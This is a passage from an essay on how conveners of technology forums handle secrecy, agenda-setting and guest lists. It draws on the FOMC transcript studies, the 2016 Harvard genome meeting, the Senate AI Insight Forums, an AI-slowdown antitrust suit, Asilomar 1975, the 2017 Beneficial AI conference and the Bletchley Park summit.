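Its weakness is that it compares the committee before and after 1993. The economy also changed, and members may simply have had less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to address this. They used the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, from August 1987 to January 2006, about 5.5 million words in total. They counted simple things, such as how often each person spoke, and used a statistical method, latent Dirichlet allocation, to identify the topics discussed. The method finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of each statement belongs to each topic. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which words to look for.

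The meetings changed a lot after 1993, becoming less interactive, more scripted and more quantitative, much as Greenspan had feared. But some of that change could again have come from the economy, so Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience at the same meetings. Publication should affect newcomers more, because outsiders know little about them and each published remark has a large effect on their reputations, while veterans' reputations are more or less settled. Everyone at a meeting faces the same economy, so a general economic trend cannot easily explain a gap that opens between newcomers and veterans.

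A gap opened between the newcomers and the veterans, and it differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In one part, members presented their reading of the economy after weeks of preparation. Relative to the veterans, the newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics here than before, which suggests that they had prepared more. Economists call this the discipline effect. In the other part, Greenspan said what he wanted to do about interest rates and the others responded, largely unscripted. Here the newcomers interrupted less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity.

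To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues adapted PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. They measured how much other members, Greenspan in particular, took up the topics a speaker raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. The measure is indirect, since it shows that colleagues paid more attention to the newcomers but not whether the committee set better interest rates.

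The findings apply only partly to technology forums. The FOMC's meetings stayed closed after 1993, but a transcript of each would be published five years later. The studies are therefore evidence about delayed publication, and a convener can't use them to predict the effects of cameras or a public gallery.

The guests also differ from FOMC members, who are economists and bankers whose careers depend partly on their reputation among other experts. FOMC members meet eight times a year and receive long briefings from staff. An AI executive at a two-day forum worries more about lawsuits, the share price and competitors, and may have prepared only briefly. Publication might still make the executive more cautious, but there is less reason to expect it to improve their preparation.

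If a committee has to publish its meetings, members can also sort out their disagreements beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this drives their results, because the effects were stronger among the regional presidents alone, who work in other cities. They also note that the Fed closely follows a federal open-government law, the Sunshine Act, which prohibits a preliminary meeting of the whole committee. Nothing similar stops guests at a private forum from settling matters outside its sessions.

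The most useful result for a convener is probably that publication improved prepared presentations but made spontaneous replies more timid. If closed forums work at all like the FOMC, a convener should publish what guests prepare in advance and be more careful about publishing their replies to each other.

### The Harvard meeting of 2016

On 10 May 2016 more than 130 scientists, company leaders, ethicists and policy makers met at Harvard Medical School to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals and testing it in laboratory cells. They called the project HGP-write, after the Human Genome Project, which had read the genome. Boeke, Church and colleagues (2016) say in *HGP-write*, their summary of the meeting, that they had wanted it to be highly open, with reporters in the room, a live video feed and discussion on social media.

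A journal's publication schedule changed the organisers' plans. They had submitted a paper about the project, and the journal's rules limited what they could say in public before it came out. The editors then asked for more on the project's ethical, social and legal aspects, which delayed the paper. News of the delay came only days before the meeting, when dozens of guests were already travelling, according to an article in The Conversation by a synthetic biology researcher who spoke to some of those invited. The organisers went ahead with the meeting, which had ethics on its agenda, but kept out nearly all journalists and asked the guests to say nothing publicly until the paper appeared.

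The organisers also told guests by email that they hoped closing the meeting would let everyone "speak freely and candidly" without worrying about being misquoted. This can't have been essential, since until that week they had intended to broadcast the whole meeting. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the hosts, told the news site STAT that he wasn't sure closing the meeting had been the best idea.

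Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, was invited to the meeting but did not attend. The day before, he posted the part of the invitation that forbade guests to bring journalists or tweet (Boston magazine, *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis*, 2016). He and Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at Northwestern University, then argued in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?* (2016) that people with a material interest in going ahead should not be the first to discuss whether to do so. They wrote that a technology that could redefine what humans have in common needs public discussion beforehand, and that theologians, philosophers and critics of synthetic biology should take part from the beginning.

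Nature News' *Plan to synthesize human genome elicits mixed response* (2016) reported that some of the project's supporters had financial stakes in companies that make DNA, including Gen9 in Massachusetts. An article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society suggested that Gen9 might be the biggest beneficiary. Church and Endy had both co-founded the company, so Endy was arguing against a project that might have made him money. His objection was also partly scientific, and a more open meeting would not have answered that part. He and Zoloth thought that other genomes would be more useful and less controversial, and when the paper came out in June they called for the organisers to abandon the project.

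The journal's embargo was a fair reason not to discuss the unpublished paper in public, but a much weaker reason to close the session on whether the project was wise. Ethicists and critics could have debated that question without seeing the paper. The organisers could also have postponed the meeting. Instead, the secrecy caused the misunderstanding it was meant to prevent. Tom Ellis, a synthetic biologist who attended, told Nature News that there had been "a lot of confusion on the day", because some guests knew about the paper's review and others were trying to find out.

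The organisers did better afterwards. They published the agenda, videos and a summary, which records that participants disagreed about the project's usefulness and ethics. The project, now called GP-write, dropped "human" from its name and widened its scope, largely because of conversations with the press and other scientists, according to its own account. Its 2018 meeting, also at Harvard, included journalists. The videos and the 2018 meeting make it hard to believe that the subject itself ever required a closed meeting.

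### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

The closed AI Insight Forums in the US Senate also drew protest. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine of them between September and December 2023 to educate senators before they wrote laws. Guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer invited every senator but not the press or the public. He argued that the format allowed a frank discussion and that ordinary public hearings could continue alongside it.

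Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors and that nobody could question them. Senators at the first forum had to submit their questions in writing rather than ask them directly. Her complaint is more damaging than a general dislike of secrecy, because the usual excuse for a private session is that it allows tougher and more honest exchanges, and the organisers had restricted the people best placed to ask awkward questions. The senators gave up, for the length of the forum, the legal power they had at a hearing to make executives explain themselves.

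Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to audit AI systems, was one of the guests. The following month, she wrote in The Atlantic that the conversation kept drifting towards what AI might one day achieve or destroy, while she was trying to draw attention to products that were already failing and harming people. Her essay is one participant's view, and others in the room may have thought the future more important, but readers could not check her account because there was no public transcript. She could publish her version, and Musk and others could give theirs to the reporters waiting outside, but the famous guests got more coverage.

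Schumer's office released the names of the guests and many of their written statements, and in May 2024 the four senators issued a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. A coalition of civil society groups replied with a "shadow report", complaining that the roadmap reflected industry's priorities. The written statements give each guest's position but not which claims the others disputed, so readers of the roadmap can't tell whether anyone at the meetings challenged its recommendations.

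Closing the forums was easier to justify than closing the Harvard meeting, because senators who know little about a technology may be embarrassed to reveal that on camera. Their embarrassment could have justified a private briefing from experts who had nothing to sell, but it is a poor reason to let executives advise in private on the regulation of their own companies.

### When competitors meet

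Closed meetings between rival companies also carry a legal risk. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise to release products more slowly could count as such an agreement even if everyone's motive is safety. On 18 September 2026, the day after the talks at Dumfries House, paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country.

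The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies coordinated largely in public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay proposing a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

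The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow their work. According to the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they don't object to a company slowing its own work for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law makes a similar distinction and generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrain them all.

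Amodei anticipated this problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The lawsuit tests which of them was right, but the court has not yet settled whether the companies made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and the judge has since refused to let it leave (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November).

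The alleged agreement took place in public, so openness clearly does not protect against being sued. Secrecy can still make a defendant's position worse, because an agreement could have been made in a private meeting. Plaintiffs who accused twelve cardboard manufacturers of fixing prices pointed to trade association meetings as an opportunity to collude. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes how an Illinois judge let the case continue in September, finding it plausible that the companies had coordinated six of seven rounds of price increases. The meetings were a minor part of the evidence. The judge found the timing of the increases much more suggestive, including one that the companies made on the same day after two and a half years without any.

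A convener who brings rival AI companies together should therefore have a competition lawyer approve a written agenda that leaves out prices, release dates and any promise about how fast each company will train new models. Companies can usually still tell each other about a safety test or a security flaw, provided each then decides for itself what to do. If the guests conclude that everyone should slow down, it is safer to recommend this to a government. The presence of officials doesn't by itself make an agreement between companies lawful, which is why Amodei wanted a waiver.

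The law therefore gives companies a self-interested reason to want a record. An agenda and accurate notes may be their best evidence that they agreed to nothing improper, although a cautious lawyer may advise a client to say little while someone is taking notes.

### Between open and closed

A convener has several options between admitting the press and closing a meeting entirely, and can use more than one in the same meeting. Each suits a particular reason for privacy.

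An open plenary suits speeches, prepared presentations and debates about whether a technology is desirable. Speakers at these sessions have decided in advance what to say, so privacy protects very little, and the Fed's experience suggests that people prepare better when they expect readers. Debates about values also have the most to gain from the effect Chambers describes, in which speakers look for reasons that outsiders could accept. The Harvard session on whether to synthesise a genome and most of the first Insight Forum belonged in an open plenary.

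A closed working group suits information that would be harmful if it spread, such as the details of a pathogen or an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. It also suits the stage of a negotiation when people need to try out concessions they may withdraw. The convener can still publish the group's question and members, so that outsiders know which interests are represented. The group should also report back to the plenary, where someone who wasn't party to the compromise can ask about it. When only one item is dangerous, the convener should close the meeting for that item and reopen it afterwards.

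A delayed transcript is justified when the danger is the immediate reaction, for example if a remark could move a share price or wreck an ongoing negotiation. It keeps the exact words and the speakers' names, so speakers must expect to answer for a bad argument eventually. The Fed waits five years to publish its transcripts, and the European Central Bank set a 30-year delay for the older minutes of its governing council. Even five years would be too long for most questions about AI, because the models and possibly some of the companies would be gone by then. A convener could instead publish the transcript shortly before a particular event, such as a government's decision on the forum's proposals, so that it can still affect the outcome.

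Publishing a transcript late doesn't remove the pressure to conform that both Fed studies found, so a convener may want to publish only part of it. The Bank of England took this approach after Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed its practices in 2014. Ellen Meade, who co-wrote the study of dissent at the Fed, told Hays in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that she expects Warsh to seek livelier debate at the Fed too.

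A summary without names is justified when speakers could suffer personally for what they say. A safety researcher who contradicts an employer in front of competitors may need permanent anonymity, because a delayed transcript would only postpone the harm. Companies have a much weaker claim to anonymity than their employees. A summary can protect the researcher and still record that three of the four developers present opposed a licence, although in a small meeting even the type of organisation may identify a speaker. If the convener expects that, asking the speaker before publishing is better than leaving the disagreement out.

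## Setting the agenda

Admitting reporters or publishing a transcript does little for the public if the convener has already set an agenda that excludes the questions the public would have asked. Guests asked which precautions an experiment needs will rarely conclude that nobody should do it. A convener can narrow the discussion this way in good faith, by wording the invitation, dividing the work among committees and drafting the statement that the guests will amend. The 1975 conference at Asilomar, where most of the narrowing happened before anyone arrived, is an unusually well-documented example. Its organisers admitted 16 journalists and taped the sessions, so outsiders can follow how the discussion narrowed.

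### The road to Asilomar

The conference grew out of a worry about one of Paul Berg's experiments. In 1971 he was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes, and then to put the product into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the last step. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH when it issued its first guidelines, reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg had discussed the new biology over dinner in 1970 with Leon Kass, who was about to publish a widely read article on its social consequences. The two men later exchanged letters on the subject, so Berg was aware of the ethical questions when he left them out of the conference.

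In June 1973, at a scientific meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different organisms. Two researchers asked the chairs to hold a discussion of the dangers. The chairs found time on the last morning, and within about half an hour those still present had voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Academy asked Berg to form it, and he chose the other members himself. Seven scientists met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and in July they published what became known as the Berg letter.

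Eleven people signed the letter. According to a history by John Lear that Fredrickson cites, Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down. Cohen worked on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and he feared that a committee without a plasmid specialist would restrict his field and spare others. He threatened to publish his own letter, and Berg then invited him to sign. Cohen evidently thought that whoever defined the problem would make the real decisions, and he could act on that because he was a prominent colleague of Berg's at the same university.

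The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viruses. They also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting of the scientists involved to discuss how to deal with the hazards.

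That last proposal settled, seven months in advance, that the conference would be about hazards and that the participants would be the scientists who did the research. In September the organising committee drew up nearly the whole programme in one day. It appointed three working groups, on plasmids and bacterial viruses, on animal viruses, and on DNA from higher organisms, to judge the hazards of their own material. None was asked to consider who should make the rules or what people would eventually use the technique for.

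### Three and a half days in February

Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice. Fredrickson's appendix lists just over 140 participants and, separately, the 16 journalists, which probably explains why accounts give different attendance figures. Nearly all the participants were scientists, and four were lawyers. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the conference ended, so the guests could not hear outside reactions before they voted.

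David Baltimore opened the meeting by saying that the hazards mattered more than the benefits. To their credit, the organisers had asked the working groups to play down the benefits, though a group with a stake in a technology usually plays them up. Baltimore also told the guests, not quite accurately, that there was nobody else to turn to if they could not reach a consensus. The same afternoon Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told them that the government would ultimately determine the policy.

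Technical presentations took up much of the next three days. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that the organisers mixed science with the discussion of risk partly because they thought the guests would get bored with risk alone. The technical arguments were fierce. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked for a show of hands from those in the plasmid group who had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to very little experience. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the strict categories the plasmid group had proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, wrote a one-person minority report asking for tighter conditions on animal viruses than the rest of his group wanted.

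On the third morning, members of Science for the People challenged the agenda itself in an open letter. The signatories included bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard and MIT. They argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. The organisers handed out copies, but the participants did not formally discuss the letter.

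The lawyers spoke that evening. Daniel Singer, who was married to the organiser Maxine Singer, said that the risks and benefits were social as well as scientific and that the public, which paid for the research, would need to have a say. Alexander Capron called the technical tone of the conference "counter-phobic behavior". Roger Dworkin described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and suggested that even the secretary of labor might have authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this frightened the scientists into uniting so that the world would see them finish what they had started. The organisers then spent the night writing a statement.

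The guests first saw the statement on the last morning, with a deadline of noon. When someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred something less formal. Sydney Brenner asked for reactions to a sentence saying that work should proceed with safeguards and that the pause was over, and Berg recorded overwhelming support. They then argued about details for hours. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, while Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Anderson voted in favour, but he told Fredrickson fifteen years later that he had done so only because he had not had time to consider all the issues and could not be completely negative.

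The participants did not vote on Science for the People's proposal. It would almost certainly have lost, so the agenda probably did not change the result of the voting. But the agenda did change what the result meant, because the scientists could say they had agreed on safeguards but not that they had considered and rejected waiting for the public.

### What the scientists agreed

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' published summary, describes four levels of containment, based on the principle that strictness should match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work needed the ordinary habits of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing coats and not eating or smoking at the bench. For low-risk work, scientists had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, keep visitors out and use safety cabinets for anything likely to produce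 a spray. Moderate-risk work required gloves and laboratories kept at lower air pressure than the corridor, so that air leaked in rather than out. The highest level required air locks, showers for workers as they left, and equipment to sterilise the waste and exhaust air.

These barriers were physical. Brenner had also promoted biological containment, the use of bacteria, plasmids and viruses too weakened to multiply outside the laboratory. The summary required it for moderate-risk and high-risk experiments and called it the most significant contribution to limiting spread. The scientists agreed to keep deferring experiments that were too dangerous even with these precautions. These used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, or involved cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as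 interim rules the day after the meeting.

Grace reports that the organisers explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the military uses of the technique. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, in their essay for Issues in Science and Technology, write that patents and the effects on farmers and food never entered the discussion, although Boyer and Cohen, who would later receive the first biotechnology patent, were both there. Contrary to the essay, the organisers' summary does touch on the difference between laboratory and industrial scale. It describes large-scale experiments as riskier than small ones and sets the ten-litre limit. It also warns that serious problems may arise when industry, medicine and agriculture apply the method, but doesn't suggest who should consider them.

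### Two readings of the narrow agenda

Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha quote these words without giving a date or occasion. On 22 April 1975, less than eight weeks after the conference, the health subcommittee of the Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee held a hearing on the relationship between a free society and its scientists. The committee's *Genetic engineering 1975* (1975) is the official record. Time's *Doomsday*, a long report on the controversy, describes this as Kennedy's first hearing on the new genetics. Kennedy therefore pursued the matter officially, but the hearing's listing does not show that he used those words there, so the quotation remains second-hand.

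The decisions were made "in private" in the sense that nobody outside the meeting could influence them. The meeting itself was not literally private, since 16 reporters attended and it had a press conference, but the embargo kept the reporters from telling anyone about the agreement in time to object.

The scientists' defenders had a good answer to Kennedy, which was that a wider agenda would have prevented any agreement. Capron came to this view too, despite his jibe in 1975. In 2000 he brought many leaders of the original meeting back to Asilomar, together with historians, ethicists, social scientists and officials. In a 2015 article, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, he recalled the consensus at the reunion that the first conference had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately kept to questions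 of safety.

Many of the people at the reunion were judging their own work, but the events of the last morning in 1975 support their judgment. The guests could barely agree on the safety of their own experiments by lunchtime. If they had also had to settle whether anyone should alter human genes, they would have left without an agreement. A session on weapons might have gone even worse, since five Soviet scientists attended and their spokesman closed the meeting with a tribute to an undivided scientific community. But this defence of the narrow agenda depends partly on the deadline, which the organisers also chose. Reaching an agreement by Thursday noon required a narrow agenda, but the moratorium could have lasted a few months longer while others discussed the remaining questions.

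The reunion also supplies evidence for the opposing view, because participants who thought the narrow agenda had worked did not want to use it again. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), they decided that the original model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become polarised, commercial interests had created conflicts among scientists, and the fights over genetically modified food had shown that a promise of containment did not answer the public's commercial and ethical concerns. Capron concluded that experts could clarify the issues but that policy should come from a more democratic process.

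Critics go further and say that the organisers removed the questions the public cared about, and that the public later raised them again, more angrily. This explains the crop controversy better than the trouble in the 1970s. The residents who packed the 1976 hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, mostly worried about escaping germs, which Asilomar had discussed. They objected that people with an interest in the research had answered the question for them. A scientist quoted in Time joked that Asilomar was probably the first time "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Adding ethics to the Asilomar agenda would not have met that objection.

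It is unclear how badly the public took the agreement at first. Fredrickson remembers the reporters who attended as generally respectful, while Time describes a burst of scare headlines. By 1977, Berg complained in a letter to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

The greater harm of the narrow agenda was probably the precedent it set. Taylor and Dewsbury, in *Barriers to inclusive deliberation and democratic governance of genetic technologies*, argue that by confining risk to technical matters the conference made it normal to treat social and economic objections as outside the scope of regulation. Questions that the organisers had only postponed came to be seen as improper. The organisers did not need to solve every problem in 1975, but they could have said which ones they were leaving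 for others and asked another body to take them up. The citizens' board in Cambridge did roughly this with the ethical issues two years later.

### The Future of Life Institute's conference of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference called Beneficial AI at the same site. It wanted to find out whether people working on AI shared a vision of the technology, and to produce a statement of principles by the end. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how it went about this.

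The staff began by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of opinions on how to manage it. They then reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for overlap and merging similar ideas. This method favours views that several reports already share, so a proposal that only one group had made, however good, was likely to disappear before any guest had seen the list.

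Next the staff surveyed the guests, who suggested changes and new principles. The staff then revised the list substantially before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles in detail. They added several, improved others and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The institute then asked everyone present how strongly they supported each version of each principle. The published list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

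The guests had more control over the wording than Berg's had in 1975. They saw a draft before they arrived and could give an opinion on each principle separately, whereas Cohen had to vote on a text he had not seen in its final form. But the institute had already decided that the result would be a list of voluntary principles. A guest who thought the meeting should instead draft a law or recommend nothing could say so in a breakout group but had little chance of changing the plan.

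A rule that requires 90% support also shapes the agenda, because in a meeting of about a hundred people, a dozen opponents can remove a principle. The rule protects minorities from having their names attached to something they reject, but it excludes the questions on which experts disagree most. Outsiders may be particularly interested in these questions, because a dispute among experts often means that the answer depends on values. The institute could have published the principles that failed and the vote on each, but its account of the process includes neither.

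One principle says that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The institute published an objection from Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who agreed with the text. As a scientist, he disliked unjustified assumptions of any kind, but the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. The vote could record that he agreed with the principle, but not that he objected to its prominence.

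### Blue and Hogan's critique

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan, two Canadian scholars, say the institute used this process to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They also say the process gave the public little chance to take part and strengthened the industry's control over the rules for AI.

The first charge has some support in the programme. One session was about what people could do now to make a good outcome from superintelligence more likely, and another was about the obstacles to human-level AI. Blue and Hogan argue that this drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. Weld made a similar complaint from inside the conference.

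But the paper's evidence is more mixed than its conclusion. It says that much of the conference was about whether to permit innovation, how to get round regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence. However, the session on law that it quotes was about how to make legal systems and treaties fairer and able to keep pace with AI, rather than how to avoid them. Another session was about how automation could increase prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose. Only one of the three groups of principles concerns long-term issues. The others include principles on people's control of their own data and against an arms race in autonomous weapons, a military subject of the kind that the organisers of 1975 kept off the agenda. The claim that advanced AI was a distraction has also become harder to defend, since heads of government and company executives were discussing it as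 an immediate problem in 2026.

Their criticism of public participation is stronger, and the institute's account supports it. The staff or the guests carried out every stage. Blue and Hogan acknowledge that the institute put the schedule and all the talks on its website, which makes the 2017 conference much more open than the Dumfries House talks. Outsiders can watch the speakers and criticise the principles, but they cannot compare the staff's first draft with the final text or see what the surveys changed. Publishing the talks made the institute easier to criticise afterwards, but outsiders had no part in choosing the questions.

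The charge about industry is the hardest to assess, because the guests included company researchers and entrepreneurs with money at stake, and their share of the places matters as much as the agenda. The institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, counts against the charge. Blue and Hogan criticise the letter too, but they concede that such a pause conflicts with the industry's pursuit of profit. An organisation that existed mainly to serve the companies would probably not have asked for it. However, the letter left the laboratories and experts to write the safety rules during the pause, which is closer to what Blue and Hogan object to.

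Blue and Hogan also state that over 1,000 people attended the conference, but other accounts say just over 100, and the smaller figure is almost certainly correct. They describe the event as an invitation-only workshop that lasted two and a half days. The institute could hardly have sent a thousand people into small groups, collected detailed comments and polled everyone on rival versions of each principle in that time. The larger number may come from the thousands of signatures that the principles gathered later. The mistake weakens their case, because an agenda approved by a hundred guests is narrower than one approved by a thousand.

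### Ways to open an agenda

A convener can ask the public for questions before writing the programme. In Fredrickson's summary, Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge board, later suggested that Berg's committee could have issued an open request for papers, sought nominations from infectious disease organisations, and approached environmental groups and occupational health bodies. Krimsky admitted that this would have risked losing control of the issues. A meeting cannot properly answer every question people send in, but a convener can limit the risk by reserving a fixed share of the sessions for outside questions.

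A call for questions can also fail because nobody has to respond to the replies. The letter from Science for the People reached everyone at Asilomar and had no effect on the programme. The convener should promise in advance to publish the main themes of the replies and say what happened to each. The call should also go out before speakers are invited, because if they have all agreed to talk about containment, nobody will be there to answer a good question about patents.

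Publishing a draft agenda gives outsiders something specific to criticise, and it would have taken the Future of Life Institute little work, since its staff had a draft ready for the guests. The danger is that outsiders can comment only on the answers and not on the questions. Taylor and Dewsbury describe a plan by the British company Oxitec to release genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. Residents worried about effects on local ecosystems, and also asked about the company's profit motive and how much say they would have. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration published a preliminary finding that the trial posed no significant risk to health or the environment, and invited comments. It received 2,641, mostly hostile, and then issued a final assessment in favour of the plan. The agency may well have been right about the risk, but its finding could not address the other complaints.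 In a non-binding vote, 58% of voters across the Keys supported the trial, but 65% of those in the proposed release area opposed it, and local officials abandoned it. A convener who publishes a draft should therefore ask outsiders whether the questions are the right ones, and leave enough time to replace some of them.

When a topic has to stay off the agenda, the convener can at least say so and explain why. Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer published their reasons for leaving ethics out of it. St George's House did better with its 2023 consultation on AI, whose report names the topics the organisers left out. "Lack of time" can justify dropping almost anything, and organisers tend to use it for the subjects that interest them least. An explanation is more useful if it names another body that will take up the question and a date by which it will do so. If no such body exists, outsiders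 learn that the organisers have dropped the subject rather than postponed it.

Another option is to reserve part of the programme for topics that the experts would not have chosen. The organisers of the 2015 summit on human gene editing tried to widen their programme. According to the *Editor's Journal* in Issues in Science and Technology, they did so after Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha had criticised the Asilomar model in the same publication. Taylor and Dewsbury count about 500 participants, including patient and public advocates, and say that much of the discussion concerned ethics. But they point out that leading scientists had called for a moratorium earlier that year, so people with serious genetic diseases, who had perhaps the most to lose from a delay, could only react to that call.

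Reserved places can also protect the organisers. When Watson became the first director of the Human Genome Project, he set aside money for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha quote him explaining that failing to do so quickly might have been falsely used as evidence that he was "a closet eugenicist". The research may have been valuable whatever his motive, but a programme that scientists create to deflect criticism is under little pressure to change what they do.

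The lawyers' evening at Asilomar was also a reserved slot, but it came after nearly all the scientific sessions and only hours before the organisers wrote their statement. The lawyers told the scientists that the public must have a say, and the scientists responded by hurrying to finish without the public. An outside session has a better chance of influencing the meeting if it is held on the first day and its speakers can put a proposal to the vote. With that power, the lawyers in 1975 could have called for a show of hands on whether to keep the moratorium until the public had taken part. The proposal would probably have lost heavily, but the scientists would have had to give their reasons for rejecting it in front of 16 reporters.

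## Choosing who is invited and testing for insider dominance

An outsider can put a proposal to a vote only if the convener has invited them, and the proposal will usually fail if everyone else in the room has a reason to reject it. The guest list therefore matters at least as much as the agenda. Critics often accuse technology forums of insider dominance, meaning that people with a professional or financial stake in the technology control the agenda or conclusions. The accusation is hard to check, partly because conveners rarely reveal much about who came and what they did. The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 are unusually good cases for testing it, because each host ran its summit differently and critics followed most of them closely.

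### Three summits by invitation

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), Velasco, Martinet and colleagues report that the host government has usually decided whom to invite. For the first summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government invited ministers from 27 countries and the European Union. Leaders from some of these countries attended the second day and agreed on an additional statement about safety testing. Company executives, academics and some campaigners also came.

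Matt Clifford, a leading figure in planning the AI Safety Summit, expected only about 100 people, divided roughly among ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), he explained that Bletchley Park was small and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting. Focus is a fair reason, because a hundred people can question each other and the crowd at a UN climate conference can't. But the organisers chose the venue, and its size doesn't explain why they invited these particular people.

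Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories wrote that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised". They objected that ministers would meet behind closed doors to discuss remote risks from the most advanced systems, while the companies that built those systems tried to shape the rules. They wanted attention to harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm's decision or being denied a fair loan because of a postcode.

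Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists signatories including union federations with tens of millions of members, Amnesty International, Consumers International, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla. By contrast, a minister later praised the summit's "unprecedented range of attendees" in a statement to the UK Parliament.

The letter contained complaints about both the topics and the choice of participants, and a host could address either complaint without addressing the other. For example, ministers could have discussed algorithmic dismissals with no trade unionist present, or invited a trade unionist to two days of talks on biological weapons. The complaint about participants is easier to check because the government published a list of them.

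South Korea and Britain ran the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, with the same 28 participants and an online meeting for leaders. Companies from several continents also signed their own text of safety promises there, but no civil society group had a text of its own.

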